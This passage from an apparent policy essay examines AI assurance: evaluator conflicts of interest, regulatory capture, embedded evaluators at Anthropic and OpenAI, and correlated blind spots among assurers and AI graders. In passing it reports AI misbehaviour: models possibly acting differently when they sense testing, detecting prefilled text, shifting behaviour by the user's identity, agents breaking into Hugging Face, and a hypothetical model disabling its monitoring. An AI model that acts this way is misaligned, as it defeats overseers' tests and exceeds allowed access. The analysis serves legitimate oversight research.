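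Family ties are a third weakness. AEF-1 covers shares that belong to an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependant, but an evaluator who gave shares in a developer to a sister, or whose sister worked there, would pass. An evaluator who hoped for another invitation from the developer, or whose main donor had invested in it, would also pass. Bak-Coleman makes these points with a story about two rag dolls who start an AI company. Their father invests in it, then one of them leaves to evaluate it with money from his charity and later accepts a job at the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

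Besides the checklist, Section 2.4 of the standard contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and an evaluator who read it honestly would mention a job offer or a sister's shares. Bak-Coleman underrates this duty in calling the evaluations "clearly captured", and none of the examples shows that a tie changed a finding. But the duty is weaker protection than a specific question, because it leaves each evaluator to decide what is relevant, and an evaluator who is convinced that a job offer doesn't matter is the most likely to leave it out.

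Adding questions about recent jobs, pending offers, close relatives and donors' investments would take the evaluators a few hours. Disqualifying everyone who answered yes might exclude all four of OpenAI's embedded assessors, because each has some relevant tie: Apollo's joint research, Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, the METR researcher who came from OpenAI, and the donations to Transluce from employees of both companies. Excluding them all would leave OpenAI with assessors who know much less about frontier models. Removing an individual from a particular evaluation is less disruptive than excluding a whole organisation, but it works only for ties that belong to individuals. It would not affect Anthropic's investment in Goodfire or whether OpenAI invites Transluce back.

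## Capture of assurers and of the regulators who depend on them

Capture is a lasting shift of oversight away from the public it is meant to serve and towards the interests of those overseen or of the assurers themselves. Conflicts of interest can cause it. For example, an evaluator negotiating for a job with a developer has a conflict of interest from the first conversation, whatever they later write. But one lenient report doesn't amount to capture, and people with no money at stake can also be captured.

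### What counts as capture

The idea of capture comes from the study of government regulators. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few companies and cost each consumer a few dollars, so only the companies organise. Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where trucks threatened the railways more, and looser where farmers owned many trucks.

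In Stigler's account, capture is close to the normal condition of regulation, so the account is little help in telling a captured agency from a healthy one. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars were too quick to infer capture whenever an industry gained from a rule. Under their three-part test, anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute; show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest; and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to plausibly cause it. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having.

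In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak described "cultural capture", which can happen without bribes or job offers. Regulators are more likely to accept a view if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, admire for their status, or know socially. Kwak's example was bank supervisors in the years leading up to the 2008 crisis. He expected these influences to matter most when a question is complicated and the evidence unclear, because people then rely on those they trust.

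Cultural capture may not meet the third part of the test, since a company that gives evaluators desks and takes them to lunch may have no plan to influence them. The definition used here therefore doesn't require intent. It does require that the company's conduct caused oversight to get worse, because budget cuts or incompetence can also have that effect.

Capture is easy to confuse with learning. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model tried to disable its monitoring, and the developer's engineers reply that a bug in the test produced the result. If the evaluator checks, finds the bug and withdraws the finding, it has learned something that would also have persuaded an outsider, and both the developer and the public benefit. If it withdraws the finding because the engineers are clever, likeable and annoyed, it has been captured, and an outsider with the same evidence would have kept the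 finding. Agreement alone doesn't show which has happened, because a careful outsider will also agree with a developer whose claims are true. The most direct way to tell is to show the evidence to someone without ties to the developer, which the developer must first permit.

Developers may capture the assurers that examine them, and assurers may capture a regulator that relies on their reports. Assurers may also gain control of the standards by which others judge them, and a government may influence an assurer for its own purposes.

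### How a regulator loses the skill to check its delegate

Aviation is the best-documented case of a regulator that came to depend on the people it had authorised to do its work. Certifying an aircraft is too large a job for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to do alone, and for decades it has let private engineers approve some designs on its behalf. The FAA once appointed these engineers individually, and they dealt directly with its staff. In 2005 it adopted rules that gave the authority to companies instead. The rules applied to Boeing from 2009, and Boeing's managers chose and supervised the employees who used the authority. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a few dozen of its staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this scheme.

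The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In Boeing's early description, MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and also let the software act at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not. A false reading from a single sensor could set the software off. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. FAA engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail after the Lion Air crash.

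Delegation gradually erodes a regulator's skill. The delegate takes over routine approvals first, because they are the easiest to hand over. Engineers learn to notice an unusual design by working through many ordinary ones, and the regulator's new recruits no longer get that practice. Meanwhile, its experienced staff retire or leave for better pay. The regulator then relies on the delegate to say which changes are important enough to report. Its staff can confirm that a file is complete but can't tell what the delegate left out of it. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had been too little involved to judge Boeing's work on MCAS independently.

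It is harder to say whether Boeing had captured the FAA, and the case is better evidence of lost skill than of capture. Oversight had certainly moved towards the company's interests. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. A few weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law expanding delegation, with the industry's support. But in 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, and a company has little reason to deceive officials it already controls.

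Boeing manages its authorised employees, but an AI developer doesn't manage its assurer's staff. The regulator could still be in a worse position than the FAA. The FAA lost skill it had built up over decades, whereas the Californian agency that will designate IVOs and the Connecticut department that will approve them have no history of assessing frontier models.

A regulator could test its dependence on an assurer by having its staff redo a few assessments each year from the raw evidence, without the assurer's help. If the staff can't reach a conclusion, the regulator depends on the assurer, even if every report so far has been right. If they often reach a different conclusion and the regulator accepts the assurer's reports anyway, capture becomes a likely explanation. The Illinois Attorney General would struggle to run such a test, because developers only have to send the office a redacted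 copy of each audit. A regulator's rejection rate is less informative, since a low rate could also mean that the assurers are good.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers could capture assurers in a more personal way now that some assurers have begun to work in developers' offices. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier models and proposed "embedded" evaluators to verify the slowdown. Each company would give outsiders such as METR ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei cited the precedent of supervisors who work alongside bank staff.

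A month later, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the publication of their conclusions. OpenAI began its own first phase with four organisations in November.

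The case for embedding auditors in AI companies is that they mainly need access to people. Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. But Chiodo also warns that auditors who get a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

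Their warnings are hard to dismiss because the contact that informs embedded evaluators is also what Kwak thought would influence them. Evaluators and developers' researchers often have the same training and worries about AI. The researchers usually know more about the model and earn more. After a few months in the same office, they also know the evaluators personally.

Experience in banking gives some support to the warnings. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too readily to the banks, and quoted one interviewee as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." That is one person's impression. Still, those supervisors had a public employer and legal powers, whereas an embedded AI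 evaluator has only an agreement with the developer.

Bak-Coleman considers the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who work at power plants, another model for embedding. The Commission normally moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI and Apollo's four months leave less time to form friendships, but also less time to learn where problems might be. Amodei proposed access without an end date.

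The AI Evaluator Forum published five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators in companies on 18 September 2026. It calls for independent evaluators and a mixture of organisations, and wants evaluators to have direct, unfiltered contact with a company's board and the same access as senior employees who do comparable work. It says redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It also says companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive such findings. These conditions deal well with pressure from management but do much less to stop friendships with staff from influencing evaluators, because none of them limits how long an evaluator may stay or requires evaluators to rotate between companies.

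The difference in size between audit teams and the companies they audit adds to the problem. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Six people can't provide that at a company with thousands of employees, so they have to ask staff where to look. The FAA similarly relied on Boeing to tell it which changes mattered.

Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a much larger evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture easily meets Anthropic's own criterion that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add only about $200 million a year to revenue of about $70 billion. But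 the Forum's letter rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the developer, and in December 2025 the two companies had set up a joint business group to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients. Whether Accenture counts as independent therefore depends on which definition is used. Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluation has no settled standards for access or reporting and no settled system of funding.

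### The dispute over METR's independence

METR attracts the most criticism because it has the most access. Gyges argues that it isn't meaningfully independent of Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from assessments of Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would be considered to have a conflict of interest.

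Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An employee had also recently left Anthropic for METR.

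The financial argument is less direct. Gyges reckons that the free tokens METR accepts from developers are worth millions of dollars, and also traces a chain of donations. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic backer of non-profit work on AI, have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split from in 2023, and later funded a programme at RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

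Bak-Coleman applies the same reasoning to the whole field. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. Page Hedley, who heads the standards group Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI, a research centre at Georgetown University and a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving".

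METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, and its spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI foundation's board after the investigation ended. METR also has many donors outside this circle, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. The $10 million from RAND would be about a seventh of the commitments METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

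AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good explanation of how the ties arose without a conspiracy. The ties can still be harmful, since Kwak's channels should work best in a small community that agrees on most things. The alternatives have their own problems. In the same week, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review one another's models, which would make the reviewers rivals of the developers instead of friends.

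Carpenter and Moss would require more than evidence of connections to establish capture. The public interest here can reasonably be defined as METR's readers getting an accurate account of the risk and of how certain METR is about it. Anyone alleging capture must then show that METR's reports depart from that standard in ways that favor the developer.

Some evidence points against capture. METR criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report and wrote that it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in that report. It also faulted Anthropic for ignoring the danger that AI research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR judged that the company's models might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold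 by mid-July. METR has also reported new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

The clearest example concerns how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public report in August said that AI had made the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", a criticism that a captured evaluator would have had every reason to withhold.

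METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about automated research in both the February and August reports. This is consistent with capture, but it is weak evidence for it. Suppose an honest evaluator would agree with four in five of a developer's overall conclusions, and a captured evaluator would agree with all of them. The honest evaluator would still agree five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so five agreements would favour capture by only three to one. That would not persuade anyone who had started out thinking capture unlikely.

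Redactions have also become more serious. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that with a few stated exceptions the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By November, Anthropic was redacting most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. Anthropic caused this change and benefits from it, but deeper access also produces more material that a competitor could use. Even with the redactions, the public learned more from the November report than it would have if METR had no internal access.

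Critics have therefore shown that METR has close ties to the companies it assesses, but not that those ties changed what it reported. Gyges partly concedes this, calling it "strange" to speak of regulatory capture when METR was never a regulator and, in Gyges's view, never independent. METR had said in earlier years that its pilots with developers were not audits. The word "capture" can still apply, because an assurer that favoured developers from the start would serve the public just as badly as one that came to favour them later. Bak-Coleman relies on a lower standard from METR's own conflict policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders would, and that loss of trust does harm even if the assessment is right.

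Comparing judgements would provide better evidence. It would support the charge if METR softened findings after the developer commented on a draft without offering new evidence, or if staff who had spent longest inside a company judged it more kindly than colleagues who read the same files elsewhere. A second evaluator with no social ties to Anthropic could also review the unredacted evidence. If its conclusions were consistently harsher, METR would need to explain the difference.

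Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra also thinks that developers' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should spend their time producing evidence. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this standard, although it left out prompts and code. Redactions prevented the November report on Anthropic from doing the same. Chiodo had predicted this kind of trouble when Amodei reserved the right to remove proprietary information. Amodei had promised never to redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question,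 not a technical one". No outsider can check how Anthropic applied the promise.

### Assurers that help to write the rules

Stigler's other main example was occupational licensing, which lets a profession use the law to limit entry. Assurers have a similar opportunity when they help to write the standards for who may do their work and what counts as doing it well. American accountants had this power for decades through their professional body, the AICPA, which set the standards for auditing listed companies until Congress created a separate oversight board after Enron's collapse.

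Assurers help write AI rules because few other people know enough to do so. METR described the basic parts of a "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, and many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. Illinois will have auditors check whether a developer follows a similar framework. METR has also commented on several drafts of US rules and guidance, testified to the Senate and advised the European AI Office under contract.

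Fathom has had a more direct influence on legislation, as the sponsor of SB 813. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that asks a legislator to introduce it and often helps to draft it. Fathom's preferred institution, the IVO, also appears in Connecticut's pilot, Virginia's study and the federal FRONTIER Act. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, signed the Forum's letter on embedding in a personal capacity. Fathom promotes a market for assurance, so its success depends on legislators accepting that private assurers should do this work. Like other advocacy groups, it will predictably recommend its own approach, IVOs, to legislators who ask how to regulate AI.

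This kind of influence becomes capture if the rules benefit assurers at the expense of relying parties. A good test is to look for provisions that the rules' drafters would find expensive, and for ties on which the rules are lenient because the drafters have them. SB 813 does fairly well on the first part of this test because its fee rule, independence requirement and yearly reports all impose costs on auditors.

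The Forum's letter does less well on the second. Its ban on other significant business with a developer protects independence, but also excludes large consultancies that compete with the Forum's non-profit members. The letter doesn't ban donations from developers' employees, which Transluce accepts, and only requires evaluators to disclose and mitigate such conflicts. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, as did a METR employee and a co-founder of AIUC. This doesn't prove a selfish motive. METR refuses such donations and would lose nothing from a stricter rule, and many of the signatories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, don't run assurers.

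California's official criteria for IVOs will be a better test because they will have legal effect. If the agency publishes the comments it receives, outsiders can compare the final criteria with what auditors, customers and consumer groups each requested. A single concession to auditors would mean little, but a series of concessions that each made audits easier to sell and harder to rely on would meet the standard Carpenter and Moss set.

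### Governments and the assurers they favour

Governments influence assurers by funding them, licensing them and inviting them into official schemes. An elected government is entitled to decide which risks assurers should examine. In March 2025, Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had dropped AI safety and fairness from the work it asked of its outside partners and had added the reduction of "ideological bias". This change of priorities followed an election, and voters could judge it. The danger is greater when a government has a stake in the verdict and so shares interests with the companies under assessment, for example because it uses the model itself or wants its country's developers to win.

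Secrecy makes this kind of influence hard to detect. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models because the evaluation criteria, the companies covered and the "trusted partners" with early access would be secret. An assurer that hopes to stay on an unpublished list has reason to avoid offending officials, and it has no published rule to appeal to if they remove it. Tech Policy Press argues that even a government tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is not independent of industry influence, though it may test models rigorously for security risks.

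An observer can detect pressure from a government by comparing how it treats assurers that have embarrassed it with how it treats those that have not. S&P removed the United States' AAA rating in August 2011. When the Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013 over its ratings of mortgage securities, S&P said the suit was retaliation for the downgrade. It withdrew that allegation when it settled in 2015 for almost $1.4 billion. Moody's, which had left the country's rating at AAA, settled similar claims with the department and several states in 2017 for $864 million. The Moody's settlement weakens the charge of retaliation, though it came later and was smaller.

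## Blind spots that assurers share

An assurer with no ties to a developer and under no government pressure can still miss a flaw. The damage is limited if another assurer catches it, but several may miss the same one, as the rating agencies did before 2008 when they all underestimated how many mortgages could fail at once. A shared blind spot is a flaw that several assessments miss because they share a method, tool, model or assumption. It can arise without dishonesty, and rules on fees, shareholdings and job offers do nothing to prevent it.

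### How shared misses add up

Suppose two assurers examine the same AI model, and each has a probability *p* of missing a certain flaw. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two assurers always miss the same things. The probability that both miss the flaw is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both assurers would miss the flaw if their misses were independent, and the rest comes from whatever makes them miss the same flaws. If each assurer misses one flaw in five, both miss a given flaw 4% of the time when the correlation r is 0, 12% when r = 0.5 and 20% when r = 1. A second opinion therefore cuts the risk of a missed flaw by 80% in the first case, by 40% in the second and not at all in the third. A regulator can't tell from two favourable reports which case applies.

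More assurers don't solve the problem if they all share its cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a model that engineers use for backup systems that fail together. Something the reviewers share makes all of them miss a flaw with probability *c*. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability *q*, so *k* reviewers all miss it with probability

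c + (1 − c) × qᵏ

If *c* is 10% and *q* is about 11%, one reviewer misses the flaw 20% of the time. Two reviewers both miss it 11.1% of the time and three all miss it 10.1% of the time, but even a thousand would all miss it 10% of the time. If the second reviewer had the same 20% miss rate but shared no blind spots with the first, the two would both miss the flaw 4% of the time.

Even that is optimistic, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

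The arithmetic is different when one assurer examines many developers. Suppose ten developers have each built a system with the same flaw, and each assessment has a 20% chance of missing it. The table compares ten assurers whose misses are independent with a single assurer whose method either finds the flaw in every system or misses it in all ten.

| | Ten independent assurers | One assurer, one method |
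|---|---|---|
| Expected number of misses | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of missing none | 11% | 80% |
| Chance of missing all ten | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |

Concentration leaves the average unchanged here but makes a general failure about two million times more likely. It also makes a perfect record more likely, so a regulator that judges assurers by their past results may come to prefer concentration, even though it sometimes fails completely. The ten independent assurers will have visible failures more often, but at least one of them will almost certainly find the flaw and can warn the other developers.

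Failures that many systems share can do more harm than the same number of unrelated failures. A hospital that discovers a flaw in its diagnostic software can switch to another vendor, unless every vendor's product has the same flaw and passed the same test.

### What assurers have in common

Different benchmarks (standard sets of test cases with scoring rules) can leave out the same things. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 of them. Of these, 34 run agents in a sandbox (a simplified environment cut off from real systems), and only three try to measure an agent's underlying dispositions. None systematically measures how safety declines over a long interaction, and nobody has checked the results against incidents in real use. Two assurers could therefore choose entirely different benchmarks from the 40 and both miss a decline in safety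 over a long interaction.

Assurers can also ask the same narrow range of questions, because having an AI model write test questions is cheaper than collecting them from people. AISI compared the two methods in a study of whether AI systems disclose their identity. Only 31% of people asked directly when the situation was ambiguous, and their questions were far more varied than the machine-generated ones. Wording and context also affected the answers more than the choice of model. Two assurers that relied on generated questions could therefore agree closely about a model and both be wrong about how it responds to the public.

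Many evaluators also run their tests with the same software, a free framework called Inspect that the British government publishes. If Inspect had a bug that counted some harmful answers as refusals, every evaluator that used the affected part would make the same mistake.

Laws and standards can spread an assumption even among assurers that use different tools. Illinois auditors will check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, many of which derive from an idea METR described in 2023. If every framework omits a danger, the audits can all be accurate without mentioning it. Assurance staff who trained together or have worked for the same few organisations may also overlook it, because they tend to worry about the same risks and trust the same kinds of evidence.

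Developers face a similar problem when they combine safety techniques in the hope that one will work if another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that this gives less protection if the techniques fail under the same conditions, and recommends more research on techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of the leading ones.

The best evidence on correlated mistakes comes from AI models. Evaluators use these models as graders because one evaluation can produce thousands of conversations, too many for people to read. Researchers can also give hundreds of models the same questions and count their errors, which nobody has done with human auditors.

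### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied a simple case in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluators or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use it, the firm that chooses second must take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluators would have given it an independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always an algorithm accurate enough that each firm will prefer it whatever the other does, even though both would do better on average if neither used it.

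The theorem fits assurance only by analogy, because AI developers don't compete for a limited number of favourable reports. But they could face a similar problem, in which each developer is right to hire the most accurate assurer available but together they lose the benefit of independent checks. The theorem doesn't show that this loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

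Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (*Picking on the Same Person*, 2022) tested whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people. The researchers divided the proportion of people whom every system failed by the proportion expected if failures were independent. By this measure, the two assurers in the earlier example would score 3 at a correlation of 0.5, because they would both miss the same 12% of flaws instead of the expected 4%.

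Bommasani and colleagues used American census data to train models for three tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. They trained all three models either on the same people's records or on separate sets of records from the same source. Across this and other datasets, sharing records generally made the models fail the same people more often, while their error rates stayed almost identical. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this effect, just as the average number of misses does not show the danger of relying on one assurer.

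Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had less consistent effects. On photographs of celebrities, models adapted from a shared foundation model failed on the same people less than models trained from scratch did. The researchers had expected the opposite. Failures overlapped more when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged foundation model than when they retrained the whole model. Two assurers that build their tools on the same AI model may therefore have different blind spots if they adapt it in different ways.

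### AI graders that make the same mistakes

A grader that would give a wrong answer itself is likely to mark that answer correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% of the time on the larger one. Random choice would give 33% and 13%, respectively.

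Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it consistently overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it failed to identify correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

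*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied this bias. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without an answer key. The researchers also measured how similar each judge's mistakes were to those of the model it was judging, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. This was partly because the similar models were often better, but the relationship remained for all nine judges when the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

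Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. This correlation doesn't show what caused the similarity. But if the trend continues, assurers that upgrade to better graders will make fewer mistakes and have more of the remaining ones in common.

Studies from 2026 tested whether a panel of graders does better than one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

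effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these cases involved ambiguous sentences that people also disagreed about, so a "wrong" answer could be defensible.

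Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91–93% of the general test items, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges with 8% error rates and that correlation would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, compared with 0.6% if they erred independently. The three models together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Mixing companies barely helped, since the correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

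Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones. But on the general items, the majority vote of all 11 models was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). On 300 safety items, the larger panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%), though the difference was only ten items. An assurer that chooses graders purely for their diversity could therefore make more mistakes.

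It is less clear why the errors coincide. Two students may fail the same exam questions because the questions are hard, not because one copied from the other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined the kind of evidence Kim and Goel had used, but estimated the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. This is a serious challenge from inside the field, since Garg worked on the study with Kim, and Raghavan worked on the original hiring theorem.

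But Jo and colleagues also found that their correction could hide shared mistakes. They had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a mistake common to all the models made a question look hard. When they included only OpenAI models, they found almost no excess correlation, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They could not determine whether most of the correlation on the leaderboards came from hard questions or from similar models.

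Kohli and Hossain avoided part of this problem by using outside measures of difficulty. In Kohli's main analysis, disagreement among people explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. In Hossain's study, adjusting for which questions were hard for weaker models left the correlation among leading models almost unchanged on the general items. Both results suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation, although a question hard for leading models may be easy for people or weaker models.

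A missed flaw is equally dangerous to someone relying on a report whatever made the graders miss it, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the graders all missed it because they are similar, a different kind of model may catch it. If the case is hard for every model, the assurer needs another method, such as having an expert read the conversations.

### Models that recognise who is testing them

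Many tests depend on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year and could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of being tested. Other tests insert text into a conversation as if the model had written it earlier, for example to see if the model will continue a harmful plan. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, examines whether models can detect such insertions. If a model can detect them and changes its behaviour, every assurer that uses this method may get misleading results.

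*User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues that Transluce published in August 2026, identified a related weakness. The researchers gave Claude models 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that includes the user's email address in the text the model reads. The identities belonged to 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities and 70 members of the general population. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade other answers and respond to requests that might be harmful. The user's identity was not directly relevant to any of these tasks.

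On average, well-known AI figures made only a small difference. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a problem. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own behaviour and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, it was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious.

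The effect also appears in other models. Zhong and colleagues tested 24 models from six families, and 22 reported less confidence in their own behaviour when they thought they were talking to Askell rather than an ordinary user. The difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. In the main experiment with Claude, an AI grader found explicit mentions of the user's identity in Claude's reasoning in fewer than 1% of trials. An assurer who read only the reasoning would therefore probably have missed the effect, though the grader searched only summaries of that reasoning.

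These changes in behaviour are not obviously harmful, but many tests of whether a model behaves well would miss them. Those tests use invented names and companies, so they can't reveal behaviour that appears only with real people the model recognises. Even assurers that compete and share no staff or funders could all miss it. Assurers who test under their own names might make a different error. The five largest effects in the study all involved AI safety researchers, some of whom test models for a living, and these testers might see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees.

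### Counting firms and counting methods

Adding more assurers may not remove shared blind spots, because many small firms may all run the same public benchmarks with the same free software and the same AI grader. They may also depend on these tools more than a large firm that can afford to develop its own. If so, breaking up a dominant assurer would create more firms without adding new ways to find flaws.

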